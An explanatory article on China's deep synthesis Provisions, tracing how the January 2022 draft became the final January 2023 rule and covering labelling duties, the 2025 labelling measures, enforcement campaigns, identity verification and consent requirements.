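# China's deep synthesis rules: the January 2022 draft and the final text

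## From deepfake concerns to a binding rule, 2019 to January 2023

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services are a Chinese regulation on services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft for comment on 28 January 2022. The binding version, which the CAC issued jointly with two ministries, took effect on 10 January 2023. It requires companies to label synthetic content, check who their users are, and register certain algorithms with the state. It was among the first binding national rules anywhere on what people now call generative AI. Both versions have 25 articles, but the numbering differs. For example, the main labelling duty is Article 14 in the draft and Article 17 in the final text.

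"Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the regulation's own term for the technology. Article 23 of the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the official text of the final Provisions, defines it as the use of generative algorithms, such as deep learning and virtual reality, to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. Six groups of examples follow:

- text, including question-and-answer dialogue;
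- speech;
- other sound, such as music;
- faces and other biometric features in images and video;
- the non-biometric content of images and video;
- digital people and virtual scenes.

Draft Article 2 had nearly the same list, but for non-biometric content in pictures it listed only editing, with image enhancement and repair as examples. The final text says "generate or edit" and puts image generation first among the examples. It therefore plainly covers a program that draws a landscape from scratch, which the draft could cover only through the words "including but not limited to".

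### How the CAC makes a rule

The CAC dates from 2014 and is part of both the Communist Party's bureaucracy and the government. It mainly controls online content, and it has since taken on cybersecurity and data policy. The fullest account of how it wrote the deep synthesis rules is *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

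The Provisions are a "departmental rule", as China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classifies them. Ministries and agencies issue such rules by their own order. The rules rank below laws, which the legislature passes, and administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. Article 2 of both versions reflects that rank by letting laws and administrative regulations prevail where they provide otherwise.

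A rule of this kind starts in one of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus. The agency has much more experience with censorship than with the technical and legal details of AI, so it relies on outside experts. According to Sheehan, a single regulation may involve more than a hundred of them, from universities, think tanks and companies, and some draft passages themselves. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus and to other ministries before it is released for public comment. After the comment period, the CAC revises the text and sends it to the ministries again before issuing the final version, which they sometimes sign alongside the CAC.

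Outsiders can observe only the public comment stage of drafting. A notice from the CAC (2026) on a different text, the Measures for Internet Information Services, shows how that stage works. The agency posted a revised draft with an explanatory note, gave an email address and a postal address, and allowed about a month for comments. This was the second public round for the draft, which revises one of the parent regulations cited in Article 1 of the deep synthesis rules. Mailed comments go to the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law. Sheehan infers that the same bureau drafted the deep synthesis rules, because the bureau that collects comments on a text has usually drafted it.

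### Face swaps and the first labelling duty

The regulation grew out of worry about deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user with the screen name "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television series, *Legend of the Condor Heroes*, with the face of the actress Yang Mi in place of Athena Chu's. The clip immediately spread and drew complaints about copyright and the use of people's likenesses. Within two days the user took it down and apologised. By April a subcommittee of the national legislature had proposed an amendment to the civil code against infringing a person's likeness through "information technology fabrication", explaining that "some ministries" had raised the problem of deepfakes.

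Meanwhile, the CAC was trying to learn about the technology. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content, with deepfakes as one of three subjects. On deepfakes, the committee mostly gathered examples and worked on detection. Sheehan treats the committee as a place where the regulator could try out ideas, which seems about right. None of the committee's known work resembles a draft of the later rule.

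The face-swapping app Zao appeared in August 2019 and within days topped the downloads in Apple's Chinese app store. Journalists asked the CAC's deputy director whether the agency would regulate it. In November the CAC, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Radio and Television Administration issued the Provisions on the Management of Online Audiovisual Information Services. Sheehan thinks the provisions were probably a hurried response to the outcry over Zao and finds their scope vague.

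Hurried or not, they contained much of what came later. In its published answers to the press, the CAC (2019) named "deepfakes" (深度伪造) as a technology that had concentrated and magnified existing risks, and listed the new duties:

- Providers and users alike had to put a prominent label on "non-authentic" audio or video that they made or spread with technologies such as deep learning and virtual reality.
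- Nobody could use those technologies to produce fake news.
- Providers had to verify users' identities, deploy tools to detect unlawful and non-authentic recordings, and set up a mechanism to refute rumours.
- New services with "media attributes or social mobilisation functions" needed a security assessment.

This was China's first labelling duty for synthetic media, and it stopped at sound and video. Written text and still pictures lay outside it.

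A year later, on 7 December 2020, the Party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025, whose many legal tasks included measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) identifies it as the first Party policy document to call for measures on either. The CAC now had a mandate, and it kept up the pressure on companies. In March 2021 regulators summoned eleven of them, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and told them to review the security of deepfake technology on their platforms (South China Morning Post, *China targets deepfakes in proposed regulation governing deep learning AI technologies*).

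### Tencent and the change of name

Thirteen months after the Party asked for rules on deepfakes, the CAC published a draft on deep synthesis. The word "deepfake" appears nowhere in its articles.

The replacement term, "deep synthesis", came from industry. In May 2020 the in-house think tank of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a very large games and video business, published a report on AI-generated content that called 2020 the first year of deep synthesis's commercialisation. According to Sheehan's summary, the report argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific label for a whole field and stigmatised useful work in entertainment, education and health care. The report acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and surveyed American and European bills as well as China's own rules. But it held that the technology "won't erode truth in society"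 and advised governments not to rush. *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (Hao, 2020), in MIT Technology Review, covered a July white paper in which Tencent urged regulators to "be prudent". The same month, the think tank published an article about the civil code's clause on fabrication, headlined *"AI深度合成"首次纳入民法典* (腾讯研究院, 2020), or "AI deep synthesis enters the civil code for the first time".

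There is good circumstantial evidence that Tencent's campaign shaped the rule's name. Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before the May 2020 report, and some uptake in policy circles over the following eighteen months. On the day the draft appeared, Zuo Xiaodong of the China Information Security Research Institute gave Global Times much the same argument for a neutral name as Tencent had made (*China mulls regulations for deep synthesis technology*, 2022). He said the technology has good uses, such as film production and giving a voice to people who cannot speak. Sheehan writes that how the term reached the drafters "remains a mystery". Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it directly, or officials may have picked up a phrase already in circulation.

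Regulators had mostly worried about swapped faces. To show how much good the technology could do, Tencent's report described many kinds of generated media that would not usually be called deepfakes. The draft rule then covered many kinds too, including generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired by helping to produce a rule that was milder in tone but much wider in reach, but also allows that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway.

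The Chinese texts give some support to that second possibility. The definition in draft Article 2 centers on "deep learning" and "virtual reality", a pairing the CAC had already used in its 2019 rules, half a year before Tencent's report. So the broad range of techniques came from the CAC itself. The draft added more kinds of content, above all text and still images, and if Tencent widened anything, it was probably the range of content.

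### The CAC's stated reasons

The CAC attached an explanatory note to the draft. Creemers's (2022) English translation for Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, covers only the articles. The note follows them in Chinese.

The CAC gave three reasons for acting. The first was obedience to the Party. The note cites the 2017 Party congress report, which called for a "clear and bright" cyberspace, and the 2020 outline. This citation is the only place where the note uses the word "deepfake". The second reason was that criminals were using deep synthesis to spread illegal information, damage reputations and impersonate people for fraud, and the CAC wanted to draw "red lines". The third was that existing rules on the technology were scattered across texts on online content, recommendation algorithms and audiovisual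 services. The CAC wanted one dedicated regulation that spelled out the duties of providers and users.

It also described the drafting in three steps. Officials first visited companies, research institutes and universities, and studied problems and regulation at home and abroad. They then held seminars with technical and legal experts on the rule's structure and main mechanisms, and finally wrote the rule. This fits the process Sheehan describes, but the note names no company or expert, so it cannot settle the question about Tencent.

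### Six dates

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2022 | The CAC publishes the draft |
| 28 February 2022 | The comment period ends |
| 3 November 2022 | A CAC executive meeting adopts the final text |
| 25 November 2022 | The heads of the CAC and two ministries sign it as Order No. 12 |
| 11 December 2022 | The CAC publishes it |
| 10 January 2023 | It takes effect |

The CAC published the final text on 11 December 2022. Many accounts wrongly say November, an understandable mistake because the order itself bears the date of signature. The table of regulations in Sheehan's 2023 paper lists 25 November as the "release date", and China Justice Observer says the CAC issued the rules on 3 November, the day of the internal meeting. The CAC's own web page, which survives in a machine-translated printout as *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022),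 is time-stamped 21:19 on 11 December. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners also gives 11 December in *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023).

The final Provisions became public sixteen days after the ministers signed them. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, on 30 November, eleven days before publication. The ministers had already signed by then, so no change between the draft and the final text can be a reaction to ChatGPT. Companies had 30 days from publication to comply.

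### From one regulator to three

The CAC published the draft alone, and draft Article 3 gave supervision only to the CAC and its local offices. Zhuang Rongwen signed the final Provisions for the CAC, Jin Zhuanglong for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Wang Xiaohong for the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Final Article 3 keeps the CAC as coordinator and adds the telecommunications and public security authorities, each within its own remit, at national and local level. Final Article 21 lets all three carry out inspections. The final text drops draft Article 24, which had reserved interpretation of the rules to the CAC.

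The parent regulation that the CAC put out for comment in 2026 shows most clearly how the three generally divide the work. In that draft, the CAC oversees content, the telecommunications authority handles market access and network resources, and the police deal with network security and online crime. The culture and broadcasting regulators, who had signed the 2019 audiovisual rules, did not sign the deep synthesis rules. Instead, Article 24, added in the final text, requires anyone who offers online publishing, cultural or audiovisual services to follow those regulators' rules too.

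The CAC often issues a draft alone and the final text jointly with other agencies, so the extra signatures are weak evidence of a dispute. The co-signing agencies can still influence the text, however. The recommendation algorithm rules followed the same path a year earlier, and their final version added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan attributes the ban to the antitrust authority, which had joined as a signatory. It is unclear whether the police had a similar influence on the deep synthesis rules. Article 7 of the final text adds a requirement that providers have a system against telecom and online fraud, which is a police matter, but the CAC had already complained of fraud in its note to the draft and could well have added the requirement itself.

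The CAC's public statements in December 2022 do not help choose between such readings. The Xinhua dispatch of 11 December, which Zhengzhou Daily (2022) printed, gives the official purposes as containing security risks, promoting the healthy development of deep synthesis services and improving supervision. Liu Xin (2022), in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, reports a CAC official's answers at greater length, but they amount to a summary of the new duties. The official explains why China needed the rules but not why the final text differs from the draft. The comments of January and February 2022 have not been found either. The two Chinese texts show the edits, but any motive for a particular edit is an inference.

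## Labelling synthetic content, from the draft to the 2025 measures

Both versions of the rule provide for two kinds of label on synthetic content. Services must add a technical mark to everything they produce, which can be invisible and must not interfere with use of the content. Only some services must also add a prominent label, which tells the public that the content is synthetic. The final text has lighter requirements for providers on both kinds of label, and it bans everyone from removing either.

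| | Draft | Final Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical mark | Article 13: add a mark by "effective" technical measures, keep logs, and be able to identify and trace the content | Article 16: add a mark by technical measures and keep logs |
| Services that need a prominent label | Article 14: five classes | Article 17: the same five classes, if the service may confuse the public |
| Position of the label | Article 14: set separately for each class | Article 17: any reasonable position |
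| All other services | Article 14: offer users a labelling function and tell them about it | Article 17: the same |
| Unlabelled content | Article 15: stop transmitting it until it has a label | No equivalent |
| Removing labels | No equivalent | Article 18: banned for everyone |

### The technical mark

Draft Article 13 required providers to be able to recognise and trace content after it had spread. The Chinese phrase (可被自身识别、追溯) refers to identification and tracing by the provider, though Creemers's translation, "self-identified and traced", could suggest that the content identifies itself. Article 16 of the CAC's final text omits this clause and the word "effective".

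A provider whose mark disappears whenever someone crops the picture would have had trouble showing, under the draft, that it could still trace its output. Article 16 of the final text requires only that the provider add a mark and keep its logs, which this provider has done.

### The prominent label and the confusion test

Draft Article 14 listed five classes of service:

- text services that simulate a person, such as chatbots and writing tools;
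- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identity;
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and bodies in images and video;
- immersive, realistic virtual scenes;
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

The last class is a catch-all, so the draft in effect required a label whenever a service generated or significantly altered content. The CAC summarized the article that way in its explanatory note.

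Article 17 of the final text keeps the draft's list but applies it only where the service "may cause public confusion or misidentification" (可能导致公众混淆或者误认). It also changes the third class from images of "virtual persons" (虚拟人物) to images of "persons" (人物). This rules out the argument that a face swap on real footage is not covered because it shows no virtual person. The English version in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) still has "virtual persons".

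The rule on where to place labels also became looser. The draft suggested putting the label in the source note for written text and using a spoken notice for audio, and it called for a conspicuous position for images of people and for virtual scenes. The final text allows any reasonable position, though the label must still be prominent.

The final text does not define confusion. Article 17 does not specify whether it covers mistakes about whether an event happened, who is speaking, or whether a human made a picture. It is also unclear whether the condition applies to the service as a whole or to each item it produces. The Chinese grammar attaches the condition to the service, so an app that can make convincing news footage would have to label its cartoons as well. If the condition applied to each item, the provider could leave the cartoons unlabelled. Under either reading, the provider makes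 the initial judgment, and the word "may" sets a low threshold.

It is also not obvious whether a listed service that confuses nobody must offer a labelling function. That duty covers services "outside the preceding paragraph", which probably includes such a service, because otherwise a generator of harmless cartoons would have lighter duties than a photo-repair tool.

### Stopping unlabelled content, and protecting labels

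Under draft Article 15, a provider that found content without a required label had to stop transmitting it at once and could resume only after labelling it. The final text omits this article. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review written nearly ten months after the 2025 measures took effect, describes a very similar duty in Article 9 of the recommendation algorithm rules, which requires a provider that discovers unlabelled synthetic information to label it before transmission continues. The CAC's note to the deep synthesis draft lists those rules among the ones already issued, so the drafters may have cut Article 15 as a duplicate. That is the simplest explanation, but no official has confirmed it, and the older duty binds providers of algorithmic recommendation services, who are not always the companies that Article 15 would have bound.

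Article 18 of the final text, which is new, bars organisations and individuals from using technical means to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label. The draft's labelling articles bound only providers, so a user who erased a label did not breach them. "Technical means" clearly covers watermark-removal software, but it is less clear whether it covers cropping a picture or taking a screenshot.

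### Four examples

| Example | Prominent label under the draft | Prominent label under the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap video | Yes, in a conspicuous position | Yes in nearly every case |
| Generated cartoon landscape | Yes, through the catch-all class | Unclear, probably not |
| Chatbot that imitates a person | Yes | Yes if people may take it for a human; otherwise unclear |
| Photo noise reduction | No, but the provider must offer a labelling function | The same |

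All four need the technical mark under both texts.

Face swaps are the easy case for labelling because their effect depends on one person passing for another. Even a clip that puts a user's face on the hero of a famous film may mislead strangers if it is shared with people who do not know the film, though a provider might argue that it fools nobody.

The change from draft to final text matters most for the cartoon landscape. Nobody would mistake it for a photograph of a real place, but many people might think an illustrator drew it. If that counts as confusion, almost all AI art needs a label; otherwise, hardly any cartoons do.

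The draft's suggested position for the label did not suit the chatbot, because a conversation has no source note. The final text solves that problem but creates another, because Article 17 does not settle whether the provider must consider people who read the chatbot's replies elsewhere. An app that identifies itself as an AI on every screen is unlikely to confuse its user, but its replies may well confuse readers once the user pastes them into a forum.

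The treatment of noise reduction depends on a different word, "significantly". Both texts name image enhancement as an example of deep synthesis, so a denoising tool built on a generative algorithm falls under the rule, while an ordinary filter does not. Cleaning up grain does not "significantly" alter a picture. However, a tool that rebuilds a blurred face has to invent some of its features, and at some point this becomes an edit that changes the person's identity, though neither text sets a threshold.

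### The 2025 measures and standard

The final Provisions left the form of labels to later documents. In August 2023 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a voluntary guide to labelling generative AI output with visible notices and hidden watermarks. Detailed binding rules followed in March 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies published the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*. The measures and an accompanying mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. In its answers to the press, the CAC called the measures a "normative document" that adds detail to existing duties, so Articles 16 to 18 of the Provisions remain in force.

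The measures distinguish explicit from implicit labels. An explicit label is one that users can clearly perceive, and it corresponds to the prominent label of Article 17. On text, it goes at the start, the end or a suitable point in between, or in the interface around the text. A video needs one on its opening frame and around the player. If a service lets users download, copy or export content, the file must carry the label too.

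The standard requires a written notice on a picture or video to contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with "generated" or "synthesised". The height of the characters must be at least 5% of the length of the frame's shortest side, and on a video the notice must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

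An implicit label sits in the file's data, where users will not easily notice it. It implements the technical mark of Article 16. Providers must write it into the metadata, the file's embedded descriptive information. The label records that the content is synthetic, who provided the service, and a reference number for the item. The standard defines an "AIGC" field for this, with a status code of 1 for content that is AI-generated, 2 for content that may be, and 3 for suspected cases. Two reserved fields can hold security data such as a digital signature.

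Watermarks embedded in the image or audio itself are optional. The CAC explained that these, and implicit labels inside plain text, were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Implicit labels are mandatory for files, but a chatbot's reply that stays on the screen has no file metadata to carry one. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* therefore overstates the duty when it describes it as universal.

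Platforms that spread content have their own duties under Article 6 of the measures. They must check uploads and add a notice in one of three strengths:

- If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the notice states this as a fact.
- If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the notice states that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice calls the content suspected.

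In each case the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. Article 10 requires uploaders to declare AI content, and the platform must remind them to do so and give them a labelling tool.

Article 9 lets a provider supply output without an explicit label if the user requests it and the user agreement states the user's duty to label the content and responsibility for it. This exemption does not cover the implicit label. The provider must keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. According to the CAC, a user who later wants to publish the content must first declare it and add a visible label.

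### How much of the draft came back

The 2025 measures mostly restored traceability, in a different form. Draft Article 13 required the provider to be able to recognise its own output. The 2025 metadata holds a name and a number that any platform can read, so more parties can trace content. But the measures require the provider to add the metadata, not to ensure that its output remains traceable. A provider has therefore still complied even if a screenshot of its output lacks the metadata.

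The 2025 measures again specify where labels must appear, much more precisely than the draft did, but they do not restore the unconditional label for providers. Article 4 of the measures applies only to services that meet the conditions of Article 17 of the final rules, so the confusion test still applies. An annex to the standard now lists text-to-image, music and text-to-video services as typical cases for an explicit label, but it repeats the same condition, so the provider of the cartoon landscape can still argue that nobody is confused.

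That argument matters much less once someone posts the picture. The platform's duty in Article 6 and the user's duty to declare both apply whether or not the content could confuse people. If the metadata is intact, a published cartoon landscape should get a notice even if its origin is obvious. For published content, the 2025 measures reach further than the draft, which placed no labelling duty on users. It is uncertain whether light editing, such as denoising a photo, calls for the new metadata, because Article 16 of the final text requires a mark on content that a service generates "or edits", while the measures define their subject as content that AI generates or synthesises.

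The measures did not revive the order to stop transmission. A platform that finds unlabelled content adds a notice and can leave the content up, although Article 9 of the recommendation algorithm rules still applies. Article 10 of the measures goes further on tampering than Article 18 of the final rules, because it also bans forging labels and supplying tools to remove them. However, it covers only "malicious" acts, while Article 18 has no such limit.

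### Compliance since September 2025

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, notes that there is little systematic, independent evidence on what platforms do in practice. The Chinese evidence is also thin, but it fairly consistently suggests that detection is patchy.

The platforms quickly announced labelling measures. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, said it would detect and tag suspected AI material that creators had not declared. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app also known as Rednote, published a three-step guide to tagging and reserved the right to add labels itself.

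Lin Ke's (林克) *AI痕迹追踪简史* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports contradictory results from press tests that autumn. In the first week, Douyin's automatic detection barely worked, while Kuaishou, a rival video app, did reasonably well. By late October, another outlet found that Douyin did best, while Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channel put no notice on AI videos that lacked a watermark. The platforms were relying mainly on existing watermarks and on creators' honesty.

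*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* found much the same in 2026. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk saw many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote in February, and the review's author still saw them there and on WeChat in early June. These spot checks give no rate of failure, but they are plausible because a screenshot, format conversion or re-export can strip the metadata. Platforms then rely on classifiers, and the review cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% on real images that AI had partly changed. Writers and digital artists also complain that platforms flag their own work as AI, and some artists now livestream themselves working to prove that it isn't.

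Providers label their output, but some charge to leave the label off. The review found that Jimeng AI (Dreamina in English), an image and video generator from ByteDance, put watermarks on free users' output but not on paying users'. Article 9 does not forbid charging for this, provided that the agreement and the logs are in place. Users can also remove labels without paying or asking the provider, using tools available on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao.

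The technical guidance on detection is not binding. Li Qiangzhi (李强治, 2025), of a state research institute, counted seven practice guides supporting the standard and expected a staged rollout. The review describes the detection guide as vague and reports finding no measurable standard in force for how much AI content a platform must catch.

### Enforcement

The CAC publishes large enforcement figures, but few of them measure labelling alone. Before the measures took effect, Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported that more than 960,000 items were removed in a campaign covering face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels. The figures closest to a count of labelling cases date from February 2026. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that 13,421 accounts were penalised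 and more than 543,000 items were removed, but the violations also included invented incidents and the impersonation of public figures.

In July 2026 the CAC reported that, over about two months of a drive to label short videos, platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos, acted against more than 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times. The drive covered every kind of label, and the cases the CAC publicised were staged dramas passed off as real life, such as fake charity appeals.

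A broader campaign against AI misuse began in April 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September authorities had acted against more than 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) attributes those figures to the second phase alone and reports more than 6 million items in the first.

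None of these totals comes with a denominator, but *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* compares the 960,000 removals in 2025 with more than 130 million video uploads a day across the Chinese internet. The comparison is rough because most uploads break no rule, but it shows that the campaigns can reach only a small part of what people post.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) records action against several apps under the 2025 measures on 25 November 2025, less than three months after the measures took effect. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced penalties for three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. Reuters reported that the statement gave no details of the penalties, and nothing published links the case to Jimeng's paid tier. TechNode's *China penalizes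 AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI measures and the labelling rules among those breached.

*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a case that the CAC published on 15 September 2026, involving a Sichuan company whose WeChat mini-program offered AI chat and image generation. The program's output had neither visible nor metadata labels, and exported files had no visible label either. The regulator found breaches of both the deep synthesis Provisions and the 2025 measures and ordered the program offline. The company had also skipped a required security assessment, so the labelling failures may not have been enough on their own to cause the removal.

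## Who had to comply, identity checks and consent

The Sichuan company offered its mini-program directly to the public, so it was a service provider. If it had bought the underlying model from another firm, the draft would have treated both firms as providers. The final text puts the model's seller in a separate category with far fewer duties.

### Providers, technical supporters and users

Draft Article 2 defined a service provider as an organisation that offers a deep synthesis service or gives technical support to one. Every duty on providers, including labelling, checking users' identities and reviewing what users made, therefore also fell on organisations that only gave technical support. The law firm Zhong Lun reads the definition the same way in its summary, *China's Draft Legislation on Deep Synthesis Technologies*.

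Article 23 of the CAC's final text separates providers, which offer a deep synthesis service, from "technical supporters" (技术支持者), which give technical support to such a service. A user is still an organisation or individual that uses a service to make, copy, publish or spread information. The final text also adds individuals to the provider and technical supporter categories. Under the draft, only organisations could be providers, so a lone developer who ran a face-swap site would not have counted as one.

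Neither text defines "technical support". Zhong Lun's *CAC Issues Landmark Rule to Rein in Deepfake Misuse* points out that the CAC avoided narrower terms such as "technology supplier", so the category may include firms that give only limited help. A literal reading could even include a company that rents out servers. That reading is probably too broad, since many of the supporters' duties concern training data and algorithms, which a server company does not control.

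Four articles set out what supporters still owe:

- Article 14: secure their training data, follow the rules on personal information and, if they supply tools for editing faces or voices, prompt users about consent.
- Article 15: regularly review their algorithms, and have certain models and tools assessed for security.
- Article 19: file their algorithms with the CAC and display the filing number.
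- Article 21: cooperate with inspections, provide technical and data support, and suspend services if regulators find a substantial security risk and order it.

Draft Article 8 required providers to remind users of their security obligations, and final Article 8 requires them to remind their suppliers ("technical supporters") as well.

### A face-swap model under both texts

Suppose a company sells a face-swap model to a video app, which runs the model on its own servers and offers it to the public.

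| Duty | Draft | Final Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Verify users' identities | Both companies | The app |
| Review what users upload and produce | Both | The app |
| Add the technical mark and any prominent label | Both | The app |
| Handle complaints and refute rumours | Both | The app |
| Secure training data | Both | Both |
| Prompt users about consent | Both | Both |
| Review algorithms | Both | Both |
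| Cooperate with inspectors | Both | Both |

The draft would have worked badly here because the seller has no direct contact with the app's users. It could not have checked their identities or reviewed their clips unless the app passed on their data, which would have given a second company a lot of personal information for no obvious benefit. The two companies could have divided the work by contract, but no clause in the draft would have released the seller from its duties.

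Under the final text, a company's category depends on what it does in each case. If a company that sells face-swapping technology also puts a demonstration page online where anyone can swap faces, it is a provider for that page and has all of a provider's duties. An app's operator keeps all its duties even if it buys the technology from another company.

Article 14 is still awkward for the seller, which must prompt users about consent even though it does not deal with them. Presumably the seller can build the notice into its software or require the app to display it.

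### Additions to the listed technologies

Besides image generation, the final text adds "digital simulation" (数字仿真) and "digital persons" (数字人物) to the item on virtual scenes, for which the draft's only example was three-dimensional reconstruction. These additions, too, mainly remove doubt. In August 2022, before the final text came out, the law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所) was already applying the draft to virtual humans, and it classed a virtual figure modelled on a real person's looks under face replacement.

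The CAC has since drafted separate rules for digital virtual humans, the Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services, which 汉坤律师事务所 (2026) dates to 3 April 2026. They were still a draft in August, when Chen Bing (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, described them for the business news outlet Yicai. The draft keeps the division of responsibility the CAC introduced in 2022, among technical supporters, service providers and service users, and adds a fourth group, the platforms that spread the content.

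### Real-name verification

Draft Article 9 required providers to verify users' real identities "according to law" and barred them from offering "information publishing services" to anyone who did not go through the check. Final Article 9 keeps both requirements and lists ways to verify identity: a mobile phone number, an identity card number, an organisation's unified social credit code, or the national network identity service. The list ends with "and other methods", so providers may use methods it does not name.

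A phone number works as an identity check because the Cybersecurity Law requires Chinese phone companies to identify their customers. Article 26 of the law, which was Article 24 before the October 2025 amendment, covers internet access, domain names, phone lines, information publishing and instant messaging. Operators of these services must require users to give their true identity and must refuse service to those who don't (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026).

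Chinese law already banned publishing services for unverified users when the CAC wrote the draft. The deep synthesis rules go further in two ways. First, Article 9 requires providers to authenticate users' identity information, while the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to ask users for true information. Second, the deep synthesis rules define "user" to include people who only make content, so providers must verify even those who never publish anything.

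Both texts expressly prohibit providers from offering information publishing services to unverified users, but neither bans all access before verification. Digital Watch's *Chinese authorities propose regulation for deepfakes* overstated the ban, as is common, when it reported that companies would have to verify users "before giving them access to relevant products or services". A person who generates a picture and keeps it on a phone is still a user whose identity the provider should verify, even though the express prohibition doesn't cover that use. Because neither text exempts private use from verification or defines an information publishing service, a cautious company might well verify everyone at sign-up, and Digital Watch's account may describe what many companies do.

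### The national network identity service in 2026

The final text named the national network identity service in 2022, when the service had no dedicated regulation. The Ministry of Public Security, the CAC and four other agencies later issued measures to govern it, and these took effect on 15 July 2025.

A person who applies with a valid identity document receives a "network number" and a "network certificate" that carries it. The number is a string of letters and digits that does not reveal who the person is. When an app needs to verify the person, the state platform checks the certificate. If the app has no legal need to keep identity documents, the platform returns only the result. The app then may not also ask for the person's name and identity number, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise or the person agrees.

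Use of the certificate is voluntary for individuals and internet platforms. An app that adopts it must give equal service to people who verify their identity another way. A deep synthesis provider can therefore keep verifying users by phone number, and cannot reserve better features for certificate holders.

Legal Daily's (法治日报) *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026) gives the Ministry of Public Security's figures for the first year of the rules on China's national online identity service. Some 40 million people had enrolled, about 3% of the population, and the service had carried out 280 million checks, or seven per enrolled person. More than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites had connected to it. WeChat, Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu let users log in with it.

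The service reduces how much identity data private companies hold and sends the checks through a single state platform. Under the measures, that platform needs separate consent to use the data for anything except identity registration and verification, unless laws or administrative regulations make an exception.

The service is still optional for deep synthesis, but official support for it is growing, and more of China's other identity systems refer to it or build on it. By the ministry's own count, 25 laws, rules and policy documents mention it, and eight documents from the past year either mention it or encourage people to use it first. In November 2026 the CAC and ten other bodies issued rules on "distributed digital identity", a voluntary, blockchain-based identity meant to work across industries and platforms. The police will verify individual applicants through the national service,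 among other channels.

### Training data

Draft Article 12 required providers to handle data lawfully and properly, keep it secure, and follow the rules on any personal information in it. Final Article 14 drops the first requirement and keeps the other two. The deletion probably matters little, because the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law apply anyway.

Both texts define training data as "labelled or benchmark datasets" used to train machine learning models, which leaves a larger gap. The definition fits a face-swap model trained on tagged photographs. But a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from unlabelled text, which a developer could argue falls outside the definition.

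### Whose consent, and who asks for it

Both texts deal with consent where a service lets people edit faces, voices or other biometric information. The draft rule applied to "significant editing functions" (显著编辑功能), and the final text removes "significant". A filter that slightly slims a face might have fallen outside the draft rule but is covered by the final one, provided it uses a generative algorithm. The final text also drops an exception where laws and administrative regulations provide otherwise. Final Article 2 has a general clause to the same effect, so the deletion changes little.

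Both versions require the provider to prompt the user, who must then inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. If a user puts a colleague's face on a dancer, the app must tell the user to ask the colleague for consent. Article 14 does not require the app to check whether the user did so.

Several accounts are wrong about who must obtain consent. Quartz (2023) reported that companies "have to get consent from individuals before making a deepfake of them". Zhong Lun's note on the draft likewise put the duty on providers. Digital Watch wrote that providers would need "user consent", which misidentifies both who must obtain consent and who must give it. Creemers's translation of the draft may be one source of the confusion, because it doesn't make clear who obtains the consent. Sheehan describes the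 duty correctly, as does Zhong Lun's later note on the final text.

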